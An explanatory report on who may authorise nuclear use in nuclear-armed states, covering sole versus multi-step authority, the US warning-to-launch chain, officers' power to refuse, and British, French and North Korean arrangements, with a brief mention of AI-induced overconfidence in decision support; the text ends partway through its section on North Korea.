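# Who can authorise nuclear use: sole-authority and multi-step systems, and the effect of AI advice

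## Authority, ability and the steps between a warning and a launch

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. They differ in who may order the weapons' use. Under sole authority, one person may lawfully give the order without anyone else's consent. The president of the United States has this power. Under multi-step authorisation, an order is valid, or the forces can carry it out, only if two or more senior officials or bodies each take a positive step. India and Pakistan have councils for this, at least on paper. In either system, an authoriser is a person or body whose agreement an order needs to be valid.

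People who can authorise nuclear use rarely see the facts for themselves. Sensors register something, officers interpret it, and advisers tell the leader what it seems to mean and what the choices are. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, describes the decision as the end of a long process through many interdependent systems. He worries that AI used in that process will give leaders false confidence in what they think they know.

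Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, people, procedures and links that inform a nuclear decision and carry the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 American NC3 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and a cost of $154 billion to sustain and modernise them from 2025 through 2034.

### From warning to launch

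Harvey (2020), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, lists four functions of a nuclear command and control system. It must detect and characterise an attack, bring the leader and senior advisers into a conference, send an authenticated decision to the forces, and keep control of surviving forces. The examples here are American because most of the public detail comes from the United States. Other states need some version of the same steps, though a state that does not plan to fire quickly can take them more slowly.

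The chain usually starts with a warning. Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a rocket engine within about a minute of launch, and ground radars detect the missile later, in mid-flight. Officers then assess whether the signals amount to an attack. The American rule is to look for two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, because the same fault is unlikely to affect both. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, an attack assessment combines sensor data with a commander's judgement of whether the data are valid.

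If the commanders are confident enough, they begin consulting the leader by telephone or video. Someone briefs the leader on the threat and the possible responses. The leader then chooses a prepared plan, asks for a new one if there is time, or waits.

The next step is authentication, which means checking that the order comes from the person entitled to give it. Staff at a command centre then turn the decision into a short coded message and transmit it. The American message is reportedly about 150 characters long. Knight-Boyle (2025) explains in *All the King's Weapons* that it contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that let the crews authenticate the order themselves, and codes that unlock the weapons. The crews check the message, unlock the missiles and fire them, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile once it has been launched.

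A leader can also order a launch without first receiving a warning. The political scientist Peter Feaver, whom Knight-Boyle quotes, distinguishes cases in which the military wakes up the president from cases in which the president wakes up the military. In the second case, there may be no incoming missile and no deadline, which would give the officers who receive the order time to ask what is going on.

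### How much time there is

Missiles fired from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and those fired from submarines close to the coast perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's note on launch authority. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, allows two minutes for launching land-based missiles in response and twelve for submarine-launched ones, which leaves at most 18 to 28 of the 30 minutes for warning and decision together. Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service think the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide.

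In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Blair (2019) worked through a hypothetical Russian attack minute by minute. Warning teams must report their level of confidence four minutes after launch. The president hears of the threat between minutes 4 and 9, gets a briefing that lasts about a minute, and deliberates from minute 10 to 17. The order goes out by minute 20, and warheads start to land around minute 27.

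In this timeline, the radars confirm the attack only between minutes ten and fifteen, so the president may be well into deliberation, or may have finished, before this second type of sensor has reported. There is also hardly any time for discussion. In Blair's account, ten or so senior advisers and commanders are on the line, if they manage to join in time, and they only listen unless the president asks for their views. If ten of them did share the seven minutes, each would get about forty seconds. A missile from a nearby submarine would land at about minute fifteen, before the president in Blair's account has given an order.

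These deadlines matter most to a state that wants the option of launch on warning, which means launching after sensors report an incoming attack but before its warheads arrive. American officials often use the term "launch under attack", which NTI defines in nearly the same way. A state may want this option because its silo-based missiles and command system may not survive the first strikes, but it risks launching in response to a false alarm. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, told Knight-Boyle that warning can inspire very high confidence but almost never certainty.

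How far the United States depends on this option is disputed. William Perry, a former secretary of defence, and Tom Collina, as quoted by Knight-Boyle, hold that American policy pushes a president towards launching under attack. The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On “Hair Trigger” Alert* denies that the country relies on launch on warning and points to the president's other choices. Both sides accept that a president may wait, but they disagree about whether a frightened person with a few minutes left would do so. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, riding out an attack gives leaders more time and lowers the risk of retaliating against a false alarm, but any nuclear detonation on American soil would be catastrophic.

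The ten-minute figure, which comes up in nearly every argument about sole authority, applies to only one scenario. Shanahan notes that leaders might have days or weeks if a conventional war turned nuclear in stages. The published figures also cover only the United States and Russia. Neighbouring adversaries have less warning, and Arceneaux and Feaver (2022), in *The Fulcrum of Fragility*, expect the pressure for speed to be greatest in states with small arsenals, little territory and a nuclear-armed enemy. A state that is prepared to absorb a strike before responding faces little of this pressure.

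### Authority and ability

Authority is the legal right to order nuclear use, and ability is the physical means to carry it out, such as codes, keys, crews and a working missile. In *The Finger on the Button*, the main comparative study of the nine nuclear-armed states, Lewis and Tertrais (2019) observe that in most, and perhaps all, authority is held much higher in the chain of command than ability. A president cannot fire a missile alone, and a submarine captain who could fire one has no right to do so without orders.

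American submarine crews had the physical ability, though not the authority, to launch their missiles without an outside code until about 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting a control device to the fleet. Until then, the safeguards against an unauthorised launch were the crew's discipline and the number of people who had to cooperate. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, argues that every state gives its military the ability to launch at some point, since somebody in uniform has to launch the weapon, and that states differ mainly in when they do so. Some do it in peacetime, others early in a crisis, and a few only deep into a war.

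The usual technical barrier is a lock that requires an enabling code before a missile or warhead can be used. Lewis and Tertrais could name only four countries known to have such locks: the United States, Russia, France and Pakistan. Narang adds that the locks are hard but not impossible to bypass, and are meant to delay unauthorised use. States can also store warheads apart from missiles, but this safeguard ends if a crisis leads them to put the two together.

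An authentication code, unlike an enabling code, shows only that the person giving the order is entitled to give it. The code that an American president carries identifies the president but does not unlock any weapons. Authentication therefore gives no protection against a bad decision by an authorised leader, such as one who has misread the situation or believes a false alarm.

### The two-person rule

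Governments often mention the two-person rule when they want to reassure people. It requires at least two people to act together at a given step in handling or launching nuclear weapons. Lewis and Tertrais show that the phrase can refer to three different arrangements:

- Joint physical action. Two people must turn keys at the same moment, or enter two codes, or supply the two parts of a single code.
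- A legally required verifier. Someone with the job of authenticating or controlling the step must be present beside the person who gives the order, and may report upwards through a separate line.
- Two chains of command. Separate orders travel down separate lines, for example one for the missiles and one for the warheads.

These safeguards make it harder for a rogue officer, a thief or a single confused crew member to use a weapon, but they constrain the leader much less. Lewis and Tertrais found that every nuclear state except North Korea claims to require two people at some point. That group includes states where one leader decides alone. A verifier or a second chain of command could restrain a leader, but only if the people involved are allowed to refuse for reasons other than a wrong code.

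### Advise, verify, block or carry out

To work out who really shares a nuclear decision, it is more useful to ask which of four things each person in the chain can do than to look at job titles and organisation charts, which are a poor guide.

An adviser can inform or persuade the leader, who is free to ignore the advice. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" for a nuclear launch but not in the "chain of command".

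To *verify* an order, the person checks that it is authentic. A failed check stops the order, but a foolish order passes if it is in the proper form.

A person can *block* an order if it cannot proceed without their agreement and they may refuse because the order seems wrong. Only someone with this power is an authoriser in the full sense.

*Carry out.* The person transmits the order, unlocks the weapon or turns the key.

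The categories are hard to separate in practice. Officers' duty to refuse an illegal order gives them only limited power to block a launch. Robert Kehler, a former head of the American nuclear forces, has written that members of the military must follow legal orders from competent authority, and the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. A refusal may also fail to stop a launch if other officers can carry it out. Five two-officer crews control each squadron of American land-based missiles, and the votes of two crews are enough to launch, even if the other three refuse.

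### Always and never

Feaver called the problem underlying the design of all these arrangements the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons should always work when the proper authority orders their use, and should never be used otherwise. Measures that serve one aim tend to hurt the other. Locks, separate storage and extra checks reduce the risk of unauthorised use, but they slow a response and give an enemy more points to attack. If officers in the field can fire on their own, an enemy gains little by killing the leader, but many more people might fire by mistake.

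Arceneaux and Feaver sort states by when political leaders give the military the ability to use nuclear weapons. Under assertive control, leaders withhold that ability until late in a crisis. Under delegative control, military units have it even in peacetime. Under conditional control, a state holds its weapons tightly in peacetime and releases them to the military early in a crisis. One drawback of conditional control is that the state loosens its hold just when information is worst and the other side is watching for signs of attack.

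Predelegation, in which a leader gives a subordinate advance permission to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, is the most direct way to favor "always". According to Lewis and Tertrais, from the mid-1960s until 1992 the commander of North American air defence could use low-yield defensive weapons over American or Canadian territory and waters, under severe restrictions and only after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. Predelegation preserves a deterrent if communications fail, but it requires an officer to judge, with little information, whether the conditions have been met.

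Devolution passes launch authority to someone else if the leader dies or disappears, often down a list fixed beforehand. The United States keeps a cabinet member away from large gatherings of the leadership for this reason. The successor takes over the whole decision, whereas an officer with predelegated authority has only limited permission. Lewis and Tertrais ask whether the public would accept a launch decision from an unelected official. Devolution is harder in a multi-step system because each authoriser may need a successor, and the surviving officers must know who all the successors are.

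The standard always/never dilemma does not account for a proper order given in error. "Never" means never without a proper order, so if a leader with sole authority launches because of a false alarm, the system has worked by this standard. Requiring a second authoriser is meant to guard against that error, but it makes "always" harder to guarantee, because one more person has to be alive, reachable and persuaded.

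### What outsiders know

The evidence is thin. Lewis and Tertrais found almost no comparative study of launch authority published after a 1975 report to the US House of Representatives, apart from a short 2017 paper by the Union of Concerned Scientists. Their work dates from 2019 and relies in places on unnamed officials. For Russia they draw heavily on a book from 2003, and some of the procedures they describe are certain only up to the early 1990s. Their table of the nine states has a question mark for six of them under who would take over in an extreme emergency. Their sources conflict even on whether the US secretary of defence has any part in the order.

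Narang says that for most other countries, analysts infer the command system from the state's broader nuclear strategy. That is reasonable when nothing better is available, but procedures inferred this way are not independent evidence of how the state would behave. Official statements also need careful reading, because a government has reason to persuade its own public that control is strict and its enemies that retaliation is certain, and outsiders cannot observe the procedure.

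## How a United States president orders nuclear use

The United States is the best place to see how sole authority works in practice because so much of its procedure is public. The president's power to order nuclear use is older than the procedure for using it, and it rests less on statute than many Americans probably assume.

### Where the power comes from

President Harry Truman had little to do with the order to use the atomic bomb in 1945. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, drafted the order, and the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved it. Groves later described Truman's part as "one of noninterference", according to Knight-Boyle. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. The chief of staff replied that nobody was to release it over Japan without the president's express authority.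 That day, Truman told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of nuclear weapons to a civilian commission. The president could direct the commission to hand them to the armed forces for whatever use he thought necessary, but the Act did not require him to approve each use after that. The question of who decides was still open in 1948. *NSC-30, “United States Policy on Atomic Warfare”*, an annotated entry in the online archive The President and the Bomb, describes how Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the army, requested a formal study in May of that year. Royall wrote that the decision could rest with the Joint Chiefs of Staff acting on their own initiative, the president, or some other agent of the government.

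In September 1948, the National Security Council concluded in a report called NSC-30 that the president would decide on the use of atomic weapons in a war, "when he considers such decision to be required". Most of the report is about whether to settle in advance if the country would use the bomb at all. The council advised against doing so, partly because any hint of American doubt might tempt the Soviet Union to attack. NSC-30 did not require the president to consult anyone, and it did not cover delegation or what should happen if the president died.

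William Perry and Tom Collina, whom Knight-Boyle quotes, hold that presidential control was originally meant to prevent nuclear weapons from ever being used again, and that speed had nothing to do with it. That fits Truman, who did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to choose the moment. But Royall wanted a clear rule so that nobody would lose time after a sudden attack. Both purposes were there from the start, and speed became the main one later. A State Department official commenting on NSC-30 worried that poor planning might force a president into a rash decision on "a very few hours' notice", which is more time than today's planners would expect a president to have.

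The legal argument has also shifted from statute towards the Constitution. In November 1950 the White House announced that, by law, only the president could authorise use of the bomb. This was a natural reading of the 1946 Act while civilians held the weapons, but a weaker one once the armed forces had them. Officials now rely mainly on the Constitution, which makes the president commander in chief, and the Congressional Research Service calls the authority inherent in that role. Lewis and Tertrais write more cautiously that the president holds it "by tradition, if not by right". In a 2013 report to Congress the Pentagon used both arguments in one sentence. It reaffirmed the rule in 2024, but the instruction that governs the detailed controls is not public.

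The commander-in-chief argument explains why no general can overrule the president, but not why the president needs nobody else's agreement. That part of the rule is mostly policy and habit. Presidents have guarded it, even against allies. Truman refused to give Britain a written promise of consultation, and later agreements contained phrases such as "if time permits". A president could adopt a different procedure at any time, and the next could drop it. Lawyers disagree about how far Congress could impose one. Bills to restrict first use were before Congress in 2025, but Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, thought them unlikely to move forward.

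### Who writes the options

For more than a decade, presidents had the authority to order nuclear use without a well-rehearsed way to exercise it. John F. Kennedy asked what he would have to say to the Pentagon's war room to launch an immediate strike. In *A Sobering Duty*, a history of how each president has dealt with this power, Kos and Gibbons (2025) say that such questions led to the practice of keeping a military aide with a briefcase near the president at all times.

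The briefcase contains a set of strike options, which officials start preparing long before any crisis. A president issues guidance on what nuclear weapons should achieve if deterrence fails, or keeps a predecessor's. The secretary of defence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, turn the guidance into more detailed instructions. Planners at Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, then pick targets and match weapons to them, while lawyers check the plans against the law of armed conflict. The planners keep updating the plans. If Russia dismantled some missile silos, for example, they would take them off the target list.

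If the president dislikes all the options, Strategic Command can put together a new strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, former officials told Knight-Boyle. But a crisis would not leave enough time to design one with hundreds of weapons and entirely new objectives. Lawyers and planners at Strategic Command, the Joint Staff and the defence secretary's office would also have to review the new plan.

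During the Cold War this meant that the planners largely determined what several presidents could have ordered, although they had no authority to order or stop a launch themselves. When officers briefed Richard Nixon on the war plan, its most limited option used 1,750 nuclear weapons. He directed the military in January 1974 to prepare smaller options, but the updated plan of 1976 did not include any. Officials in the defence secretary's office struggled to check what was in the plan, because the military authorities who controlled it kept telling them they had "no need to know". Kos and Gibbons found that civilian officials could not properly compare the plan with presidents' guidance until 1985.

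### From the conference call to the keys

If satellite data indicate a missile launch, officers first bring in advisers to help confirm what is happening, and then increasingly senior people. In a massive surprise attack, they would skip most of these steps. The head of Strategic Command, or the duty officer in charge of the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon, would probably bring in the president immediately.

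This first call is an emergency conference, where participants discuss the threat and possible responses. Once the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the duty officer opens a formal nuclear decision conference to select, communicate and authenticate an order. Jimmy Carter took part in a simulated missile attack in October 1977 and appears to have cut the number of people on these calls afterwards. That presumably made the calls faster but gave the president less advice. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said the whole system is "not designed to debate the decision".

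The president chooses from the "Black Book" in a briefcase known as the football, which weighs about 40 pounds. The book was once a heavy set of war plans. Carter wanted something he could use in a real attack, so he asked for the options on a single sheet. A former aide to Bill Clinton compared the simplified list to the breakfast menu at Denny's, an American diner chain. Public accounts disagree about what else is in the football. Knight-Boyle and Kos and Gibbons write that it contains communications equipment, whereas Lewis and Tertrais say that it is not a communication device, though they think photographs show a portable one in a side pocket. The president has other secure lines, so the disagreement matters mainly because it shows how uncertain public knowledge is of even the best-documented system.

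To authenticate the order, the duty officer at the Pentagon reads a challenge code and the president gives the matching response from a card called the biscuit. The exchange is reportedly short, perhaps two letters of the military alphabet, such as "Delta-Echo". The National Security Agency produces the card.

Presidents have not always kept track of the card they use to prove their identity when ordering a nuclear strike. Jimmy Carter's reportedly went to the dry cleaner's in a suit, and Ronald Reagan's ended up in a plastic bag with his clothes at the hospital after he was shot in 1981. Bill Clinton is said to have lost his for months, though this is hard to reconcile with reports that the codes change daily, since someone should have noticed the loss within a day or so. A president without the card still has the legal right to order a strike but would have more trouble proving who is calling.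 The Pentagon's inspector general indicated in 2022 that there is a procedure for a lost or stolen nuclear football, but most of that report is classified.

Once satisfied, the command centre can encode and transmit the order in about a minute. The message normally goes through Strategic Command's operations centre in Nebraska. Both centres have backup aircraft, and the one that replaces the Nebraska centre can also launch land-based missiles if the underground launch centres cannot.

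The crews take a sealed card from a safe and compare its codes with those in the message. On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer must each enter a combination to open a double safe, which also contains the firing key. Four officers take part in the launch, and the missiles are ready about 15 minutes after the order. Land-based missiles can launch in as little as two minutes. Normally two crews in separate capsules must turn their keys at the same time. However, Lewis and Tertrais, citing a letter by Blair, write that a single crew can launch up to 50 missiles in some circumstances.

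### The secretary, the chairman and Strategic Command

The secretary of defence looks more like a second authoriser than anyone else around the president. The secretary is a civilian who ranks directly below the president in the ordinary military chain of command. Brian McKeon, a former acting undersecretary of defence, told the Senate in 2017 that a nuclear order would follow that chain, from the president to the secretary and then to the head of Strategic Command. In 1976, an anonymous official told a reporter that a president could not launch without "involving" the secretary.

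Other well-placed sources describe the secretary of defense's role differently. Perry, a former secretary, says that the order can go directly from the president to the commanders and that the secretary is "not necessarily in that loop". Blair wrote that the secretary has no particular role and does not need to confirm the order. In an Air Force doctrine document, the order goes through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs instead. The Congressional Research Service has changed its account. In 2016 it wrote that the secretary would confirm that the order came from the president. A later version was vaguer, and the current one mentions the secretary only as a participant in the emergency conference.

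Lewis and Tertrais, who collected most of these statements, leave the matter unresolved. McKeon may have been describing the formal chain of command, while Perry and Blair were describing the route an order would take when time is short. If McKeon is also right about the route, an unreachable secretary might delay an order, and one who was on the line would have a chance to argue. But none of these accounts gives the secretary a veto, and Perry says the secretary has no authority to stop the order. The secretary therefore advises and may verify the order, and a secretary in the chain would also help carry it out.

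The chairman's position is clearer. The chairman is outside the chain of command, but helps to authenticate the order in the decision conference and makes sure that the president understands what it would do. The chairman's role is therefore to advise and verify, and also to help transmit the order if the Air Force document is correct.

The head of Strategic Command has no more legal power than the chairman to overrule a president, but is probably more important in a crisis. This officer would have seen the warning data, and would usually brief the president on the options and then direct the forces that carry out the choice. General John Hyten told Congress when he was nominated for the post that his job would be to give advice and that only the president had the authority to order a launch. Robert Kehler, who held the post before him, told Knight-Boyle that if a president had called without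 any obvious reason, he would first have asked his own operations centre why the president was asking about nuclear weapons, and then whether the circumstances were extreme and vital interests were at stake. If the answer was no, he said, his duty was to ask the president for more information, which he distinguished from saying "no".

Kos and Gibbons argue that in practice this requires the president to consult, because the emergency conference would have to come before any order. Their claim is probably too strong. The president has to speak to somebody at a command centre, but that person may be a duty officer whose formal task is to check a code. The president does not have to wait for anyone more senior, or listen to them. James Schlesinger in 1974 and Mark Milley in 2021 tried to make sure that they would hear of any order, but neither had the legal power to stop one.

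### Whether officers could refuse

Officers have a duty to refuse illegal orders, but one who mistakenly refuses a legal order can face up to five years' confinement in peacetime and the death penalty in wartime. An officer ordered to carry out a nuclear strike would judge the order by the law of armed conflict, which requires that an attack be necessary, distinguish military targets from civilians, and not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military aim.

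Military lawyers have already applied these principles to every option in the Black Book, which makes a refusal much harder to justify. Because they have cleared strikes of this kind, an officer who refused would have to argue that the strike is unlawful in these particular circumstances. That is a judgement about whether the strike is necessary, and the officer would have to defend it against the commander in chief, possibly within minutes. Hyten said that senior officers faced with an illegal order would offer the president legal ways to reach the same objective, so even a successful objection might end in a different nuclear strike.

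The law can also allow very large strikes. Greg Weaver, the former Pentagon planner, told Knight-Boyle that an option that would kill 7 million Russian civilians but save 170 million American ones would be proportionate, as long as someone could show that it would have that effect. On this reasoning, the larger the attack a president believes is coming, the larger the lawful response. A false warning of a massive attack could make a massive launch look legal to everyone on the call, since they would all be relying on the same sensors.

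Few people would be in a position to object to a launch order. Crews in underground capsules do not learn why the president gave it, and Peter Feaver told the Senate in 2017 that officers presume an order is legal if it reaches them through the proper chain. That leaves the duty officer at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command to object. Kehler said he could not imagine them simply going along with an illegal order, but said it was theoretically possible.

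Former officials tend to find these safeguards more reassuring than outside critics do. At the 2017 Senate hearing, the first on launch authority in a congressional committee since 1976, all three witnesses pointed to layers of existing safeguards and urged caution about changes (Reif, 2017, *Senate Examines Launch Authority*). According to the Washington Times (2017), they held that the president lacks complete authority to strike first when there is no imminent threat, but struggled to define "imminent". *The President (Probably) Isn't Going To Nuke Anything This Week* (CNAS, 2021), a commentary from a Washington think tank, similarly argues that presidents cannot use nuclear weapons however they personally wish. The Congressional Research Service, by contrast, sees no legal barrier to first use apart from the law of armed conflict.

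The legal check is most reassuring when a president calls the Pentagon on a quiet day and demands a strike, because officers would have time to ask questions and the legal case for a strike would be weak. Kehler calls this "the most unlikely of the most unlikely scenarios". Weaver agrees that it is not the main danger, but he sees little protection against an erratic president during a war, when the commander in chief has wide powers and a strike is easier to justify. The legal check is therefore weakest in wartime, when a nuclear order is most likely, and it doesn't cover orders that are lawful but unwise.

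### Delegation and succession

For much of the Cold War, the president was not the only person who could lawfully order nuclear use. In April 1956 Dwight Eisenhower gave air defence forces permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. Broader instructions he approved in 1959 let certain senior commanders order a nuclear response to a major attack if they had no time to consult the president or could not reach him. The United States then had little early warning and no efficient way to send a president's order to the forces. Eisenhower asked his advisers to imagine a field commander whose radar shows enemy bombers about to attack.

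In January 1961, McGeorge Bundy, an adviser to Kennedy, warned him that a subordinate might start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative if he faced substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president. Kennedy still left the instructions in place. Under Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, the top six or seven commanders had authority to order nuclear use under these instructions.

Standing orders code-named Furtherance called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. The response apparently did not depend on which country had attacked. In October 1968 every adviser at a meeting with President Johnson recommended changing the orders. Johnson removed automatic elements and instructed commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional forces only.

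Accounts differ on when presidents stopped delegating this authority. Lewis and Tertrais write that the general delegation ended in 1968 and that only the air defence commander's limited authority continued, until 1992. Kos and Gibbons write that presidents up to Reagan delegated in some form and that Clinton reportedly rolled the practice back. Clinton took office in 1993, so both accounts can be right only if some other delegation was still in place then. Much of the record is still secret. Kehler writes that officials gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits", and that better warning and communications made delegation easier to give up. Delegation is still legal, according to Lewis and Tertrais, because a president may delegate powers in any field. A future president could therefore bring it back without asking Congress.

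If a president dies, the vice president takes over, followed in the line of succession by the speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and the members of the cabinet in a fixed order. Under the 25th Amendment, ratified in 1967, a vice president can also become acting president while the president is unable to serve. By 2019 this had happened three times, for a few hours each, while a president was having surgery. The vice president has their own football and code card, which saves time in a sudden handover but creates another set of equipment to protect. After rioters came close to Vice President Mike Pence's football in the Capitol on 6 January 2021, members of Congress raised concerns that led to the inspector general's report.

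The rules worked badly on the day of the Reagan shooting. Vice President George H. W. Bush was on a trip to Texas. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defence, ordered bomber crews to stay in their alert areas, and Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, argued with him because he feared that Weinberger had raised the alert level of the whole force. Haig then told reporters that he was in charge at the White House and that the secretary of state was next in line after the vice president, which left out both congressional leaders. The following day Weinberger sent the White House a Pentagon directive that defined the national command authority as the president and the secretary of defence, or their deputies and successors, and did not mention the secretary of state.

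## Britain, France and North Korea: one decider, with different arrangements around that person

In Britain, France and North Korea, as in the United States, one person has sole authority over nuclear use, but the people around that person have different jobs. A British prime minister needs two officials to authenticate the order. In France, a chain of inspectors and gendarmes, separate from the crews who would fire, checks that the forces do what the president ordered. In North Korea, Kim Jong Un has a command body whose members he appoints.

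Much of the public detail on Britain and France comes through Lewis and Tertrais. North Korea has published legal texts on who can authorise nuclear use, but outsiders know almost nothing about how it would apply them.

### The prime minister and the two authenticators

In its 2015 defence review, the British government wrote that "only the Prime Minister can authorize the use of nuclear weapons", and the historian Peter Hennessy calls activating the codes "a purely prime ministerial function". This authority looks less absolute because British ministers traditionally take big decisions together. Today they could discuss nuclear use in the National Security Council, in its nuclear subcommittee of seven ministers, or in an ad hoc war cabinet. In secret correspondence in 1961, Harold Macmillan left nuclear retaliation to "Ministers, or the Prime Minister on behalf of the Government", which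 lets the prime minister act when the others cannot meet.

Lewis and Tertrais seem unsure how much the custom matters. Their conclusions place Britain among the parliamentary systems, where they think one individual would not really decide alone, whatever the law, but their table of the nine states lists "No" for Britain under collective deliberation. The table describes the rule more accurately. A prime minister would have strong political reasons to involve colleagues if there were time, but nothing in the known procedure makes an order invalid without a minister's agreement.

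The prime minister could give the order from a targeting centre in Pindar, a bunker complex under Whitehall. The prime minister could also give it from anywhere else with secure communications and two senior authenticators, one civilian and one military, from the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet. The order then goes to an operations room at Northwood, a military headquarters near London, where two officers authenticate it with combinations of letters and numbers. Staff encode it, and two people authenticate it again at each further stage without decoding it. On the submarine, the executive officer and the weapons systems officer check the message. The captain and the executive officer then open the safe that holds the codes and the firing trigger.

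All these checks are only for authentication. The two Cabinet Office authenticators could presumably hold up an order by refusing to do their part, but Lewis and Tertrais record no right to refuse an order on the grounds that it seems unwise.

British submarines also have no locks that need an enabling code. The Ministry of Defence argued in 2007 that such locks are not relevant on a submarine, because so many people there have to act together. Without the locks, the crew can physically fire without help from the shore, as American crews could until about 1997.

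Experts disagree about whether Britain's prime minister needs the agreement of the chief of the defence staff, the country's most senior officer, to order nuclear use. Hennessy surmised that the prime minister cannot issue the firing directive unless the chief "concurs and places his codes alongside those of the Prime Minister". Another British expert, Shaun Gregory, had presumed in 1996 that the prime minister needed the chief's help. If Hennessy were right, the chief would be a second authoriser and Britain would not have sole authority. Lewis and Tertrais think he is wrong, because key former officials vigorously disputed the claim in 2018. Those officials were in a position to know, but they are anonymous, and the table still has a question mark beside the chief. The chief probably advises and helps to carry out the order, without having a veto.

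The monarch is the formal head of the armed forces but is not a reliable safeguard against a wrongful launch order. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017), Ministry of Defence officials who judge an order wrongful can lawfully appeal to the monarch to overturn it, but the organisation's summary gives no source for this. Lewis and Tertrais mention the monarch only as someone the prime minister might consult informally, and their account of the order includes no step at which an official could refer it to the palace. By constitutional convention the monarch acts on the advice of ministers, so the official would be asking the monarch to overrule the prime minister in the middle of a nuclear crisis. Someone might still try this if the crisis lasted for days.

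The Union of Concerned Scientists also overstates Parliament's power when it says a vote of no confidence would force the prime minister to resign immediately. James Callaghan lost such a vote in March 1979 and stayed in office until after the election in May. To stop a launch, members of Parliament would have to learn of the order before the missiles left.

### The French president and the chain that checks the order

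Article 15 of the French constitution makes the president head of the armed forces and chair of the national defence councils. Only the Defence Code explicitly mentions the president's power to use nuclear weapons, and it does so mainly by describing another person's duty. As revised in 2009, the code makes the chief of the defence staff responsible for ensuring that the forces carry out the president's order of engagement.

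The political basis is probably more important. France decided in 1962 that voters would elect the president directly, and Lewis and Tertrais trace the proposal partly to the president's authority over nuclear weapons. The president may discuss a strike in the Nuclear Weapons Council, a smaller version of the Defence Council, but has no formal duty to consult anyone.

The French president could give the order from the Jupiter command post under the Élysée Palace. In the late 1960s the president's code was a series of six numbers, and until at least the 1980s the president carried it on a small card. A military aide also carries a satchel, but people who know the system tend to play down its importance. The head of the president's personal military staff, a five-star general, reportedly authenticates the order by entering a code of his own. The order is then supposed to go directly to the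 forces, while the chief of the defence staff makes sure they carry out the order the president gave. If the normal network fails, vehicles dispersed around the country can send the order through antennas hung from balloons.

The general's code raises the same difficulty as the British chief's. If the order cannot go out without it, he can physically stop a launch. But Lewis and Tertrais describe his role as authentication, and they found no rule that lets him withhold the code because he disagrees with the order. He also works for the president, so he is an unlikely person to hold a veto.

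France adds a set of procedures called "government control", for which the prime minister is responsible. The nuclear weapons inspector, a general with nuclear experience, makes sure that the procedures work and reports directly to the president. The procedures have two main parts. The "control of commitment" ensures that the president can give an order at any time and that nobody without the authority can give one. The "control of conformity of use" ensures that the forces carry out the order exactly as given. The people who carry out these checks belong to a "security chain", separate from the "implementation chain" that would fire the weapons. In most cases the security chain includes a special unit of the Gendarmerie, a police force with military status. This unit reports to the defence minister's personal office.

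None of this restrains the president. A gendarme's job includes stopping a crew from firing without an order, but not blocking a genuine order because it seems mad. The French arrangement probably protects better against a rogue commander than a second key in the same crew would, because the gendarmes and the crew answer to different superiors.

European plans to rely more on French and British nuclear weapons did not change who could authorise their use in 2025. In a televised address on 5 March, President Emmanuel Macron opened a debate about protecting European allies with the French deterrent, but said the decision to use it would remain with the French president. In the Northwood Declaration that July, Britain and France agreed that they could coordinate their nuclear forces but described them as independent. A prime minister and a president might therefore confer in a crisis, but neither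 would need the other's consent.

### North Korea's law of 2022 and constitution of 2026

Under a North Korean law of 2013, only a final order from the supreme commander of the army could release nuclear weapons. A new law replaced it in September 2022. APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, by the South Korean defence researcher Lee Sangkyu, examines the three clauses of the new law's Article 3, which deals with command. The first clause puts the nuclear forces under the "monolithic command" of the president of State Affairs, according to the official English text as TASS reported it. Kim holds that post and is also the supreme commander, so both laws give the authority to the same person.

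The second clause creates a state nuclear forces command organisation. Kim appoints its members, and they assist him in making nuclear decisions and carrying them out. Lee thinks the body might hold a conference to weigh the political, economic and diplomatic consequences of a strike. Even if it did, its legal task is to assist, and the clause does not require Kim to get its agreement.

The third clause covers an attack on the leadership. If an attack by hostile forces endangers the command and control system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following an "operation plan decided in advance". Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, interpreted this as a warning that killing the leaders would not neutralise the weapons. The United States and South Korea had rehearsed such an attack, often called a decapitation strike, in joint exercises.

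North Korea's parliament revised the constitution on 23 March 2026. The South Korean government released a text in May, and North Korea posted the full text on its official web portal in November (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers*). The constitution had been offline since March 2024, according to Cole (2026, *North Korea drops new constitution*). The November version also contains the delegation clause, which the Russian news agency Sputnik describes from the published text in a Chinese-language report, *朝鲜首次公布新宪法，承认存在朝韩两个国家* (2026).

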